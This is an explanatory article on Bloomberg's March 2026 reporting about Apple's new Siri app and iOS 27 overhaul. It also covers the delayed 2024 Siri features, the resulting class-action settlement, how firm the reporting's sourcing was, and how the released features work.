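# Bloomberg's March 2026 reports on Apple's Siri app and the iOS 27 Siri overhaul

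## What was Siri before March 2026, and why was Apple rebuilding it?

Siri is the voice assistant Apple builds into the iPhone and its other devices. It answers spoken or typed questions and carries out requests such as setting a timer or sending a message. Siri began as an app from a start-up of the same name, a spin-off from the research institute SRI International. Apple bought the start-up and, in October 2011, made Siri part of the iPhone 4S.

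Between March 24 and 31, 2026, Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman described a new version of Siri that Apple was testing. It had its own chatbot-style app, let users ask it questions from inside other apps, and could act on their personal data. Apple announced it as Siri AI on June 8 and released a beta in September with iOS 27, that year's version of the iPhone's operating system. Apple had already promised the central features in June 2024, advertised them, and publicly postponed them once.

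### Commands and chatbots

The older Siri turned the user's speech into text, then tried to match the text to an item on a list of known tasks, such as sending a message or checking the weather. Programmers call these tasks "intents". Pierce Freeman explains in Bored Reading's *Large language models are a sustaining innovation for Siri* that the matching might rely on keywords or on a trained model that sorted each sentence into one of a fixed number of classes. Siri then passed the request to the code for that intent. "Remind me to call Sarah at six" would match the intent for creating a reminder, and the reminder code would then need a task (call Sarah) and a time (six).

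Siri apologized or searched the web when a request matched nothing on the list. For this reason, The New York Times in March 2023 called Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant "command-and control systems", in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Declares That Voice Assistants Have Lost*. John Burkey, a former Siri engineer, told the newspaper that adding some new phrases could mean rebuilding Siri's whole database of words, which took up to six weeks, and that a more complex feature, such as a new search tool, could take nearly a year, according to Cult of Mac.

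A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, has no such list. It runs on a large language model, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the words likely to come next. The model composes its reply piece by piece from the user's words and the conversation so far, so almost any phrasing gets an answer, though it may be wrong. In 2023 TechCentral, a South African technology site, asked both Siri and ChatGPT for a chocolate cupcake recipe. Siri returned three web links, and the site found it very limited compared with ChatGPT.

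The old design had an advantage. Once Siri had matched a request to "set a timer", it ran code that set a timer. A language model on its own produces only text, so developers have to connect it to the functions that open apps, search files or send messages. With those connections it becomes an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in other software as well as answering questions. In an article about the original Siri app, the Computer History Museum describes connecting services as a problem that generative AI has barely begun to solve. For instance, an agent that picks a well-reviewed restaurant also has to check with a mapping service that the journey there is reasonable.

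### The June 2024 preview

Apple shows app developers the next versions of its operating systems each June at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC). Developers then get a developer beta, an unfinished version for testing their apps, and the public usually gets the finished system in September. Some features come later, in numbered updates during the following year.

At WWDC on June 10, 2024, Apple (2024) introduced Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Many of the models behind it run on the device itself. Harder requests go to larger models on Apple's servers through Private Cloud Compute, a system that Apple designed so that the servers would neither keep the user's data nor expose it. Most of the features were modest ones: tools for rewriting and summarising text, picture generation, and an option to pass a question to ChatGPT with the user's permission.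 Siri got a new look, typed requests and answers about how to use the device. Apple also previewed three abilities that went a good deal further:

- Personal context, the ability to find and use information in a user's messages, emails, photos and other content. Apple's example was "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended", where the user need not remember whether Jamie had sent a text or an email.
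- Onscreen awareness, the ability to work with whatever the screen is showing. If a friend texts a new address, the user can say "Add this address to his contact card."
- Control within apps, with hundreds of new actions in Apple's software and other companies'. "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia" was one of the examples.

Requests like these are hard to handle with a list of intents. To play the podcast Jamie recommended, Siri has to search two or more apps for the recommendation, identify the programme, find the episode and start it. Programmers also can't write out in advance every way a user might ask. Apple was promising an assistant that could understand loosely worded requests as a chatbot does, with the access to apps that comes from being built into the operating system.

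The announcement was less clear about when the three abilities would be available. Its main text described them in the future tense, and Apple added that some features would arrive "over the course of the next year", but a caption read "Siri can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps". The iPhone 16 went on sale that September, and Apple Intelligence reached the public on October 28 without the three abilities.

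Apple had been advertising them anyway, according to buyers who later sued. Their lawyers, Clarkson, Hart, Thompson and colleagues (2026), describe a campaign of presentations, commercials and online videos in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*. One video, released shortly before the phones, showed the actor Bella Ramsey using the enhanced Siri.

### The delay of March 2025

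On March 7, 2025, Apple acknowledged that the work was taking "longer than we thought" and said it expected to deliver "in the coming year" (Axios, *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025). In the full statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri*, Apple named the missing features as awareness of personal context and the ability to act within and across apps.

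A week later, Gurman reported that Robby Walker, the executive in charge of Siri, had told staff at an internal meeting that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, highlighted that passage. At those rates, between one in five and one in three requests goes wrong, which is a lot for software that sends people's photos and messages on their behalf.

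At WWDC in June 2025, Apple "only glancingly acknowledged" its unkept promises on stage (Michigan Public, 2025). In interviews, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, said that the new Siri's first architecture, or underlying design, had been too limited to reach the quality Apple wanted. By that spring, Apple had decided to move Siri entirely to a second architecture that it had been planning (MacRumors, *Apple Explains Why Personalized Siri Features Have Still Yet to Launch*, 2025). Apple was still rebuilding Siri in 2026 because of that decision.

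Federighi also insisted that the first version had worked, and Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, denied that the 2024 presentation had been "demoware", software good only for a demonstration. Federighi said the second version was running too, but as Pixel Envy's *Apple Insists It Had a Working Version of Personalized Siri Features* noted, he would not show either version or give a date more specific than 2026. The public therefore had only Apple's word for both claims. Walker's figure gives Apple's account some support, since it describes software that existed and usually worked, but it also shows that the software was far from ready to be used to sell phones.

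### The class action

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in federal court in northern California on March 19, 2025, twelve days after Apple announced the delay. Seven related cases followed, and the lawyers combined them into one complaint of more than 200 pages.

The buyers argued that they had overpaid for their phones because Apple had advertised Siri features that did not yet exist. According to Clarkson and colleagues, they pointed to a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective buyers were more interested in an upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature. They also cited the National Advertising Division, a US advertising watchdog, which had found that Apple's phrase "available now" conveyed that the updated Siri was ready at launch. Apple replied that it had already delivered nearly two dozen other Apple Intelligence features, that it had said from the start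 that features would arrive over time, and that the buyers had not properly shown that they relied on the claims about Siri.

The two sides reached an agreement in principle in December 2025, without a court deciding who was right. On May 5, 2026, the buyers' lawyers filed a settlement under which Apple pays $250 million. Apple admitted no wrongdoing. It said it had settled claims about "the availability of two additional features" so that it could concentrate on its business, according to *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026).

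The settlement covers US residents who bought one of seven iPhone models in the United States between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025, other than for resale. The models are the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max and the iPhone 16, 16e, 16 Plus, 16 Pro and 16 Pro Max, about 37 million phones in all. Claimants must also show that they expected one of the Siri features when they bought the phone and did not receive it.

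The standard payment is $25 a phone, but it can rise to $95 if few people claim or fall below $25 if very many do. Roughly $174 million will be left for claimants after lawyers' fees of up to $70 million, about $5.4 million of administration and some smaller sums. That is enough for about 7 million claims at $25 a phone, or about 1.8 million at $95. The newsletter TidBITS arrived at the same thresholds in May, according to Lake. In November the buyers' lawyers told the court that, based on early participation, claimants would probably get at least $61.06, which is their experts' estimate of how much each buyer overpaid. A payment of $61.06 implies only about 2.8 million claims, or about 8% of the phones.

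Judge Noël Wise of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the class action settlement preliminary approval on July 17, 2026 (*Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Five of the plaintiffs had objected that the deal treated claims of very different value alike. Wise disagreed, reasoning that the promised Siri features were worth the same on every phone. The court later moved the final hearing up from September 29, 2027 to February 24, 2027, according to PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected*. As of December 7, 2026, buyers had until December 21 to claim, object or opt out, and no one gets paid unless the judge grants final approval. The deal does not cover shareholders' lawsuits over the same delays. In one, South Korea's National Pension Service leads investors who argue that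 the delays cost them billions, according to Fortune (2026).

### Trouble in testing, February 2026

Apple told the public only that the new Siri would come in 2026. Internally, it was aiming for March, with iOS 26.4, an update to the system it had released the previous autumn. The rebuilt Siri ran on an architecture known internally as Linwood and on Apple's own models, which were starting to incorporate technology from Google's Gemini under a deal announced in January.

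On February 11, 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Apple's latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags* that the March target was slipping (Gurman, 2026). Apple was now working to spread the features over several updates, with some possibly delayed until iOS 26.5 in May and others until iOS 27 in September. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter said that Siri did not always process requests properly or took too long, that it cut off users who spoke quickly, and that it sometimes handed questions to ChatGPT when Apple's own technology should have been able to answer them. Apple declined to comment.

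Personal context seemed the feature most likely to be late. Test versions of iOS 26.5 included a switch that let employees turn on a "preview" of it, and Gurman inferred that Apple was considering releasing it with a warning that it was unfinished. The more advanced controls within apps, meant to let a user find, edit and send a photo with one command, were also behind. Early support for them existed but did not always work reliably.

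Gurman suggested that Apple's strictness about privacy might be one reason the personal-data features were taking so long. He did not attribute this explanation to a source, but it fits what Federighi had told employees the week before. Federighi said that companies in the industry usually sent users' questions to servers that log them, and that Apple would keep such data on the device or on servers built to protect it. Gurman also wrote that Apple was working on a more thorough overhaul for iOS 27, a chatbot-like Siri that Bloomberg had first reported on in January.

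By February 13 Apple had told CNBC that it still planned to launch in 2026, as nextpit (2026) noted. On March 23, the day before Gurman's first report on the new Siri app, iPhone owners had none of the three abilities Apple had promised at WWDC twenty-one months earlier. Apple's lawyers spent that day in a third round of mediation with people who had bought phones to get those abilities.

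## What did Bloomberg report between March 24 and 31, 2026?

Bloomberg published news articles by Gurman about the new Siri on March 24, 26 and 31, and he also covered it on March 29 in Power On, his Sunday newsletter. The features he described were for iOS 27 and its iPad and Mac counterparts. Most of this reporting is behind Bloomberg's paywall, so many readers learned of it from technology sites that quoted or summarized it, sometimes loosely.

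### March 24: an app, a button and a new look

In the first article, reprinted by the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *Apple plans AI reboot with Siri app, new look and ‘Ask Siri’* (2026), Gurman wrote that Apple was "testing a standalone app" for Siri and a feature called "Ask Siri". He described Apple's goal as a "systemwide AI agent with deep integration across applications", as quoted in Cult of Mac's *What the new, AI-powered Siri will look like (and do)* (2026). He ranked the ability to hold a conversation with Siri, by text or by voice, as the most significant change, according to another copy of the article, Bloomberg's *Apple plans AI reboot with Siri app, new look and ‘ask siri’*.

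The app, for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, would give users one place to find their earlier conversations. Gurman reported that the main screen would show these as a list or as a grid of rounded rectangles, and that users could pin, save and search them. A conversation would look like a thread in Apple's Messages app, with a switch for voice mode and an option to attach documents or photos for Siri to analyze. Siri would suggest opening questions based on what the user had asked before.

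People would still activate Siri by voice or with the iPhone's side button, but Apple was testing a replacement for the glowing screen border introduced in 2024. In one test design, Siri appeared in the Dynamic Island, the pill-shaped display area around the front camera, with the prompt "Search or Ask".

"Ask Siri" would let a user select something in an app and send it to a new Siri conversation, for instance to learn more about a highlighted passage or to find related emails. Cult of Mac quoted Gurman as writing that the option would appear in menus "across built-in apps", meaning Apple's. iClarified's *Apple to Launch Standalone Siri App and Chatbot Experience in iOS 27* (2026) described it more broadly, as working with text in any app. A second new button, "Write with Siri", would sit at the top of the keyboard and open Writing Tools, Apple's existing drafting and editing features, so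 the change would be to make them easier to find.

Apple was also working to replace Spotlight, its built-in search, with Siri. One search field would then cover the user's files and apps as well as broader questions. Siri would answer from the web with summaries, bullet points and images, and would also produce longer summaries of the day's news from Apple News articles. Siri Suggestions, the apps and content that the iPhone proposes on its own, would stay and draw on more of the user's data, according to the summary of the plan in MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul*.

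Gurman also reported that Siri would use messages, emails and notes to carry out requests, take account of what was on the screen, and control functions inside apps. Apple had promised all of this in June 2024, and Gurman's report added only a later date. People involved in the work believed that most of the features Apple had already announced "won't be ready until this fall", according to Macworld's *iOS 27 rumored to bring a totally new Siri interface* (2026). Six weeks earlier, Gurman had still described an effort to spread them over the spring and autumn updates. In January, Apple had still been aiming to include them in iOS 26.4, but it released that update without them in the same week as Gurman's March 24 article.

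### March 26 and 29: outside assistants

On March 26 Gurman reported that Apple planned to open Siri to AI assistants from other companies. Bloomberg called this a "major move aimed at bolstering the iPhone as an AI platform" in *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026). Siri could already pass questions to ChatGPT under a partnership with OpenAI. Apple had said in 2024 that it wanted to add others, such as Google's Gemini, but it never did.

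Apple now planned to build a general system, called Extensions, instead of negotiating with one company at a time. iPhone users with the Gemini or Anthropic's Claude app installed could select it in Settings and then have Siri send it questions, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026). Developers would first have to update their apps.

9to5Mac's *iOS 27* pointed out that the plan did not affect Apple's separate agreement with Google. Under that agreement, Gemini technology would help run Siri itself for every user, while Google's chatbot would be one of several that users could add through Extensions.

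Besides people's accounts, Gurman had evidence for this claim from test versions of Apple's software. He quoted a message there, according to which Extensions let "agents from installed apps" connect to Siri itself, to the Siri app and to other parts of the device's software. From the same menu, users would be able to open a new section of the App Store and find more assistants.

Gurman repeated the quotation in his March 29 newsletter. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature* summarized the newsletter and described the quotation as fine print in the Settings app of an internal version of iOS 27. Sellers (2026), in *Gurman doubles down on statement that Apple plans to add an Extensions*, dated the wording to March 26 and treated the newsletter largely as a restatement. Gurman did add a description of the App Store section, which he called "a marketplace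 of sorts for third-party AI integrations".

### March 31: several requests at once

The last of the four pieces was about a smaller feature. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Apple was testing a way for Siri to handle several requests in a single query. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Update Will Let Users Make Multiple Requests at Once* gave the example of getting directions and messaging them to someone. Since 2023, users had been able to give Siri one command after another without repeating its name, but they still had to make each request separately.

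Apple was also testing a keyboard that would suggest grammar corrections and alternative words as well as fixing typing errors. Apple had not decided whether to include it in iOS 27.

Gurman also reported that Apple was internally labelling some of the new Siri features "Preview". AppleInsider's *Improved Siri will understand multiple commands in a single sentence* said the label could mean that the features would arrive after the first release of iOS 27, or that Apple would release them on time as unfinished betas. MacRumors favoured the second reading because Apple had released some of its first Apple Intelligence features as betas. It also warned that Apple could hold some features back until an update in spring 2027. The label was consistent with the "preview" switch that Gurman had described in February.

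### How firmly Gurman put each claim

In the table, "planned" marks a feature that Gurman said Apple intended to release. "In development" and "in testing" mark work in progress, such as software that employees were trying out, which Apple might not release.

| Claim | Date | How firmly Gurman put it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with Siri by text and voice | March 24 | Planned |
| A Siri app for the iPhone, iPad and Mac | March 24 | In testing |
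| "Ask Siri" in the menus of Apple's built-in apps | March 24 | In testing, though he also wrote that it "will appear" |
| "Write with Siri" at the top of the keyboard | March 24 | In development |
| Siri in the Dynamic Island, with a "Search or Ask" prompt | March 24 | In testing, as one possible design |
| Siri in place of Spotlight | March 24 | In development |
| Answers from the web and Apple News | March 24 | Planned |
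| Use of personal data, awareness of the screen and control within apps | March 24 | Planned, mostly for the autumn |
| Access to Siri for outside assistants, through Extensions | March 26 | Planned |
| An App Store section for Extensions | March 26, with more on March 29 | Planned |
| Several commands in one request | March 31 | In testing |
| A keyboard that suggests grammar fixes and alternative words | March 31 | In testing, with its place in iOS 27 undecided |
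| A "Preview" label on some Siri features | March 31 | In use inside Apple, and likely at release |

The Siri app was the headline feature but also one of the less certain ones. Cult of Mac wrote only that Apple "might even launch" an app, and Gurman cautioned that Apple's plans and timing could change.

### What the sourcing could establish

Bloomberg attributed nearly all of this to "people with knowledge of the matter", who spoke on condition of anonymity because Apple's plans were private. This is common in reporting on unreleased Apple products, since employees who discuss them openly risk their jobs. Readers therefore cannot tell how many people spoke to Gurman, how close they were to the work, or whether one person was the source of several claims.

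Dozens of other outlets repeated Bloomberg's reports without adding evidence. The sites quoted above had no Apple sources of their own. Reuters asked Apple about the March 31 article, but Apple did not immediately respond. By late March, Apple had confirmed little beyond the date of WWDC, a promise of AI news there, and that Google's Gemini would power the new Siri. Engadget's *Apple could give Siri a standalone app and an 'Ask Siri' button* called the Gemini partnership "the only real confirmation Apple has offered".

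The detail of the March 24 article counts in its favor. To know the layout of a screen or the words of a prompt, a person has to see them or hear about them from someone who has, and anyone can check these details once the product is out. The technology writer M.G. Siegler concluded in *Apple Realizes There Should Be An App For That* that Gurman had either seen the app or spoken to someone who could describe it. Bloomberg's later article, *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (May 28, 2026), gave a stronger basis for its claims, citing "information viewed by Bloomberg" as well as unnamed people.

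The Extensions message was better evidence than a person's recollection, because a source can misremember or exaggerate a plan more easily than a line of text. MacRumors noticed that the message also mentioned "the Siri app", which suggests that the app was far enough along by then for Apple to refer to it in text written for users. But readers still had to trust Bloomberg that the message was genuine, and Apple's engineers could easily delete the line from the test version.

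Such sources and internal text can therefore show that Apple was working on something in March 2026. They are much weaker evidence of what it would release in September, because Apple routinely changes or drops things it has built. Gurman wrote in May that Apple "often tests multiple designs of features internally", as quoted in Engadget's *Here's what Apple's Siri overhaul for iOS 27 could look like* (2026).

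9to5Mac's *Apple planning to ‘deeply’ integrate Gemini-backed Siri into multiple core apps* summarized the recent examples he had given in his January newsletter. Apple had paused an AI overhaul of Safari that was supposed to judge how trustworthy a document was and compare information from several sources. It had started over on AI health features. It had also dropped the idea of separate chatbots inside Safari, TV, Health, Music and Podcasts after its AI chief, John Giannandrea, left, and would build the new Siri into its apps instead.

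A company can drop a working feature because it has changed its supplier or management, and can later bring it back. In the same newsletter, Gurman reported that Apple had scaled back World Knowledge Answers, a project to compete with ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity, as it turned to Google's technology. By March 31, the name had reappeared in news reports as one Apple might use for Siri's summaries of information from the web.

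### The January report and the missing app

Gurman had already described much of this product on January 21, when he reported in *Apple to revamp Siri as built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* that Apple would turn Siri into its first AI chatbot later in the year. The chatbot would take typed and spoken questions, search the web, analyze uploaded files, use personal data and see what was on the screen. It would also generate images and help with coding. According to MacRumors' *A Siri Chatbot is Coming in iOS 27* (2026), Apple was still considering how much the chatbot should remember from past conversations and might limit its memory to protect privacy.

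The January report also described a change of mind at Apple. In June 2025 Federighi had told Tom's Guide that Apple did not intend to make people go through "some chat experience" whenever they had a task. Gurman quoted the remark again on March 24 and added that Apple was still unlikely to call the new Siri a chatbot.

The first of three differences between the January and March reports was the code name. Bloomberg's January text has "Campos", both in the syndicated copy and in the passages quoted in Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026). Summaries of the March 24 article by iClarified and by iPhone in Canada, in *Apple Testing Standalone Siri App and Major AI Overhaul for iOS 27* (2026), have "Campo". Bloomberg probably changed the spelling, since two sites are unlikely to have dropped the same letter by chance, but it is unclear which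 form Apple's employees used.

In January, Apple planned to release the Siri abilities it had promised in 2024 first, in iOS 26.4 and with Siri's existing look, and then the chatbot in September. After testing problems in February, Apple moved most of the promised abilities to the September release.

On March 24 Gurman described a Siri app for customers' devices, and readers argued about how this differed from his earlier reports. In January he had written that Apple was testing a "standalone Siri app" but "doesn't plan to offer that version to customers", as quoted in iDrop News' *Apple’s AI Pivot*. Apple would instead build the chatbot into its operating systems. A September 2025 report described an internal app resembling ChatGPT that employees used to test the new Siri. Gurman did not expect Apple to release that app either, according to BGR's *Apple Built A ChatGPT-Style App To Test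 The New Siri*.

MacRumors commented, "It appears plans have changed." One of its readers replied that either plans had changed or Gurman had been wrong again, and chose the second.

The reader's view has some merit, because a reporter can explain away almost any failed prediction by saying that the company changed its plans, and outsiders can seldom check. Gurman's sources in January may have known about the test app without knowing what Apple's executives were considering for it. TechRepublic's *Apple’s New Siri With ChatGPT-Like Features Could Be Coming Soon* reported that Apple had reversed an earlier position against a dedicated AI app, but it relied on Gurman for this, so it can't settle whether he was right.

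Even so, a change of plan is the more likely explanation. The January and March reports agree that an app existed and that Apple was testing it, which sources inside Apple were best placed to know. They disagree only about what Apple meant to do with it. MacRumors overstated the contradiction by recalling that Gurman had said Apple "was not going to develop" an app. He had ruled out only the release of "that version", and Apple could have kept a rough test app internal while designing a better one for the public.

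Apple also had good reasons to reconsider. People have several conversations with a chatbot over days or weeks and need somewhere to find them again. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, complained in January that users could never go back to what Siri had told them, whereas he returned to old ChatGPT conversations almost every day. Apple had added apps to existing services before. iDrop News noted that HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices, and iCloud Drive, its online file storage, both began without apps. The Home and Files apps followed two or three iOS versions later.

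### How people received the news

Siegler was among the more enthusiastic commentators, though he spent much of his article mocking Apple for taking so long. He had suggested in June 2024 that people might come to expect a chatbot from Apple, and that Siri and Spotlight might merge. He thought Apple could both offer an app and build its assistant into the iPhone, while OpenAI and other rivals could only offer an app. But he doubted that users would understand "Search or Ask", and worried that relying on Google might leave Apple unable to catch up in the technology itself.

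Ryan Christoffel (2026) was even more hopeful, arguing on April 1 in *iOS 27’s new Siri is coming* that the reported features went far beyond what Apple originally promised and sounded worth the wait.

Other outlets focused on the delays. Engadget said it was hard to know how substantial the first part of the overhaul would be, given how often the schedule had slipped in the previous two months alone. The German technology site heise said only that Apple "considers" an app and a button in *iOS 27*, and noted that the assistant Apple had announced two years earlier was still missing. iPhone in Canada called it "pretty sad" that Apple had needed so long, and Google's help, to produce an AI version of Siri, and saw no point in turning on Apple Intelligence as it then stood.

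Readers who commented on MacRumors were wearier than the journalists. After the March 31 report, the comment with the most votes came from a reader who said they would believe it when they saw it. Another pointed out that Amazon's Echo speakers had handled combined commands since 2019. A third asked whether Apple hadn't already announced all this at WWDC in 2024. Apple had announced the features that used personal data at that event.

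## How do the Siri app, "Ask Siri" and the Dynamic Island design work?

Between March and WWDC in June, Gurman reported design details that his first articles had left out, such as how long the app would keep conversations and which gesture would open the "Search or Ask" prompt. Some of the most detailed guides to the design date from the summer, when developers and the public were testing beta versions.

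### The Siri app

According to MacRumors (2026), Gurman reported in May that users could choose whether the app opened on its grid of past conversations or on a new chat, and that a "+" button would let them upload images and documents. At the start of June he reported that conversations would sync through iCloud. Apple employees were comparing the app to Google's Gemini, according to iClarified's *Siri App to Sync Conversations Across Devices via iCloud* (2026).

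Apple (2026) announced the app and its syncing on June 8. A user can start a conversation on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone, iPad, Apple Watch or Vision Pro headset. MacRumors reported in *Apple Unveils All-New Siri App Across iOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate* (2026) that the app has text and voice modes. Miller (2026) pointed out in *iOS 27 adds an all-new app to your iPhone’s Home Screen* that this is the first Siri app to come preinstalled on the iPhone, since people had to download the start-up's original app.

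The Siri app shows past conversations as a list by default, and users can switch to a grid from a menu in the upper-right corner, according to iPhone Life's *Siri App*. For the public beta, Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* describes a search button, a "+" button for images and documents, and a press-and-hold menu for pinning, renaming or deleting a conversation. Replies can contain images and cards of text. Engadget does not mention a choice of opening screen.

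Engadget noted that the app does not save certain short requests, such as "set a timer" or "play a song", in its history. Otherwise, someone who sets three timers a day would add more than a thousand entries in a year and have to scroll past them to find a conversation about a holiday.

Gurman's May report on automatic deletion was accurate, including the time limits. In Settings > Siri > Keep Conversations, users can have the phone delete conversations after 30 days or one year, or keep them forever. The setting starts at "Forever", as Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* pointed out, so users have to turn on automatic deletion themselves. Tom's Guide called years of stored questions "an unnecessary privacy liability". The Next Web had presented the feature as a way to set Apple apart from rivals whose temporary chat modes also have to be turned on. Unlike with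 a temporary chat, users set the timer once and don't have to decide before each conversation whether it is sensitive. But even the shortest setting keeps a conversation for 30 days unless the user deletes it by hand.

### The Dynamic Island and the swipe

In the test design that Gurman described in March, the Dynamic Island showed a glowing icon and the label "searching" while Siri worked on a request. It then grew into a larger translucent panel with the results, and users could pull the panel down to open a conversation, according to MacRumors.

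In May Gurman reported that swiping down from the top center of the screen, in any app, would bring up a "Search or Ask" bar in the Dynamic Island. 9to5Mac quoted him as writing that the bar resembled Spotlight but could show "more advanced results and additional data from within apps". People could also use it to open apps, start text messages, add calendar appointments and search the web, according to MacRumors' round-up of his reports, *Siri in iOS 27*.

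The swipe had opened Notification Center, the list of recent alerts, since iOS 5 in 2011. On June 5, three days before WWDC, Gurman reported that, to resolve the conflict, Apple would move Notification Center to a swipe from the top-left corner and have new alerts slide in from the left instead of the top (MacRumors' *iOS 27 Notifications Will Slide in From Left Side* (2026)). A swipe on the right would still open Control Center, the panel of quick settings.

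Apple adopted nearly all of this. According to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, the user swipes down and types or speaks a question. An animation plays while Siri works, and then the Siri bubble expands into a short answer. A question about the weather brings up a forecast, and a question about the day's appointments brings up a list laid out as in the Calendar app. Swiping down on the answer opens a text bar for a follow-up question, with a "+" button for adding files. MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026) describes the bubble as glassy and brightly colored. Neither Apple's announcement nor the MacRumors guides mention the "searching" label, which the animation may have replaced.

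The side button and the spoken "Hey Siri" still work, so nobody needs the swipe to reach Siri. But turning on Siri AI changes how people open their notifications, even if they never use the swipe for Siri. PhoneArena found that Notification Center then opens only from the top-left corner, and suggested that the alerts sliding in from that side help people remember where it went. According to Cult of Mac, the change affects both iPhones and iPads, but only when Siri AI is on. Older iPhones that cannot run Siri AI therefore keep the 2011 gesture for notifications. Anyone who has turned Siri AI on can go back to the previous assistant, which Apple now calls Siri Classic, in Settings.

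In exchange, users can search from inside any app. Beebom's *iOS 27 Added One Gesture to the Dynamic Island*, written after trying the beta, called the swipe a small but necessary addition that Apple should have made long ago.

### Did Siri replace Spotlight?

Gurman reported in March that Siri would replace Spotlight. Whether it did depends on the device and on whether "Spotlight" means the search screen or the search system behind it.

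MacRumors and Beebom both say that "Search or Ask" replaces the old Spotlight screen on the iPhone. Beebom's writer still calls it Spotlight because the old search functions are still there. On the iPad and Mac, Apple kept the name and built Siri into Spotlight.

The Mac shows most clearly how the two fit together. Pressing Command and the space bar, the usual shortcut for Spotlight, opens a "Search or Ask" field for finding files or asking Siri a question, according to MacRumors' *macOS 27 Golden Gate Hands-On* (2026). If the user asks a question, the search bar expands to hold the conversation, and the user can move and resize it. MacStories' *macOS 27 Golden Gate* contrasted this with earlier versions of macOS, which confined Siri to a button in the menu bar.

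Spotlight still works behind the iPhone's search screen too. Apple promises better results "in Spotlight, Photos, and Mail" in its iOS 27 release notes, reproduced in iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026), and Siri uses Spotlight's index to find a user's messages and files. Gurman's wording fits the iPhone's search screen well enough, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that Apple would retire Spotlight.

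### "Ask Siri"

Gurman had said that "Ask Siri" would appear in context menus, the short lists of commands that open when a user right-clicks an item on a computer or touches and holds it on a phone.

Apple's announcement made it hard to tell which devices would get the option. In a passage about the iPad and Mac, Apple wrote that Siri was part of "systemwide context menus" and that users could control-click to ask about images, files or text, but it did not call the option "Ask Siri" there. Control-clicking means holding down a key while clicking, as people do on a Mac, so a reader could easily have concluded that the iPhone would not get the option.

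The iPhone has this feature under the name that Gurman reported, "Ask Siri". According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, people with Siri AI can touch and hold something on the screen, such as a file or a photo, and choose "Ask Siri" from the pop-up menu. On the Mac, "Ask Siri" is a field at the top of the context menu. According to MacStories, a user can select several files in Finder, the Mac's file manager, right-click them and ask one question about all of them. Apple promised the function for the iPad in its announcement but didn't name it.

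The option also works in more apps than Gurman's phrase "across built-in apps" suggested. MacRumors' guide to Siri AI says it works in any app, as iClarified said in March. In one of the guide's examples, the user presses and holds a picture on a web page in Safari, then asks Siri about it.

The menu mostly saves users from copying text. To ask a separate chatbot about a paragraph in an email, a person has to copy the paragraph, open the chatbot, paste the text and add a question. "Ask Siri" includes the selected text with the question, so the user can just ask "What does this mean?" If the user cannot select something, they can take a screenshot and ask about that, according to Apple's guide.

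### "Write with Siri" and the keyboard

The writing feature Apple released does more than Gurman had described. He had called "Write with Siri" little more than a new button for Writing Tools, which had mostly worked on existing text, but Siri AI can also write a first draft from a description of what the user needs. MacRumors' examples include drafting a thank-you note for a gift, turning bullet points into a paragraph, and asking how to improve an email. According to Apple's release notes, this works virtually anywhere people type, though some Apple Intelligence features may have usage limits.

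In Mail and Messages, Siri also imitates how the user writes to each person. According to the release notes, it reuses phrases and punctuation from the user's earlier conversations with that person. In Apple's example, someone normally sends their manager short bullet points, so Siri uses short bullet points when it drafts an email to that manager.

People who do not use Siri AI keep the older Writing Tools, according to the section on Apple Intelligence in Apple's *iPhone User Guide*.

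Gurman reported on March 31 on keyboard suggestions that included grammar corrections and alternative words for text that is already correct. The grammar corrections arrived. Apple said in June that Siri "automatically proofreads for users as they type", including in most apps from other companies. By November, Apple was crediting the feature to Apple Intelligence and saying that it checks spelling and grammar and offers suggestions. Apple's descriptions do not mention the alternative words.

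### One conversation, from the iPhone to the Mac

During the week of WWDC, Apple executives answered journalists' questions at Apple Park, the company's headquarters. Mike Rockwell, who runs Siri engineering, gave a demonstration there about a potluck, a lunch to which every guest brings a dish. Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* described what he did. With Apple's instructions for the swipe and the syncing added, a full session goes like this:

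1. The user swipes down from the top center of the iPhone's screen. "Search or Ask" appears, and the user types or says, "What is everyone bringing to the potluck?"
2. The Siri animation plays in the Dynamic Island. Siri finds the answers in several separate text messages and shows them together on the screen.
3. The user asks which drinks would go well with the food. Siri already has the dishes from the first answer, so the user does not list them again. For the drinks, Siri turns to Apple's World Knowledge Service, which supplies information from outside the phone.
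4. The user swipes down on the answer to expand it. When Rockwell did this, the Siri app opened, with more of the answer to scroll through.
5. iCloud copies the conversation to the user's other devices. Later, at a Mac, the user opens the Siri app, finds the conversation among the others and asks for a shopping list.

Rockwell's demonstration covered steps two to four. Accounts of the fourth step differ slightly. Tom's Guide reported that the swipe led straight into the app, while MacRumors' guide describes a text bar that opens beneath the answer. Gurman had reported a conversation view with an option to open the full app, which could explain both descriptions.

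The Mac user in step five could also start from Spotlight. Spotlight's search field also includes chat history, according to MacRumors (2026).

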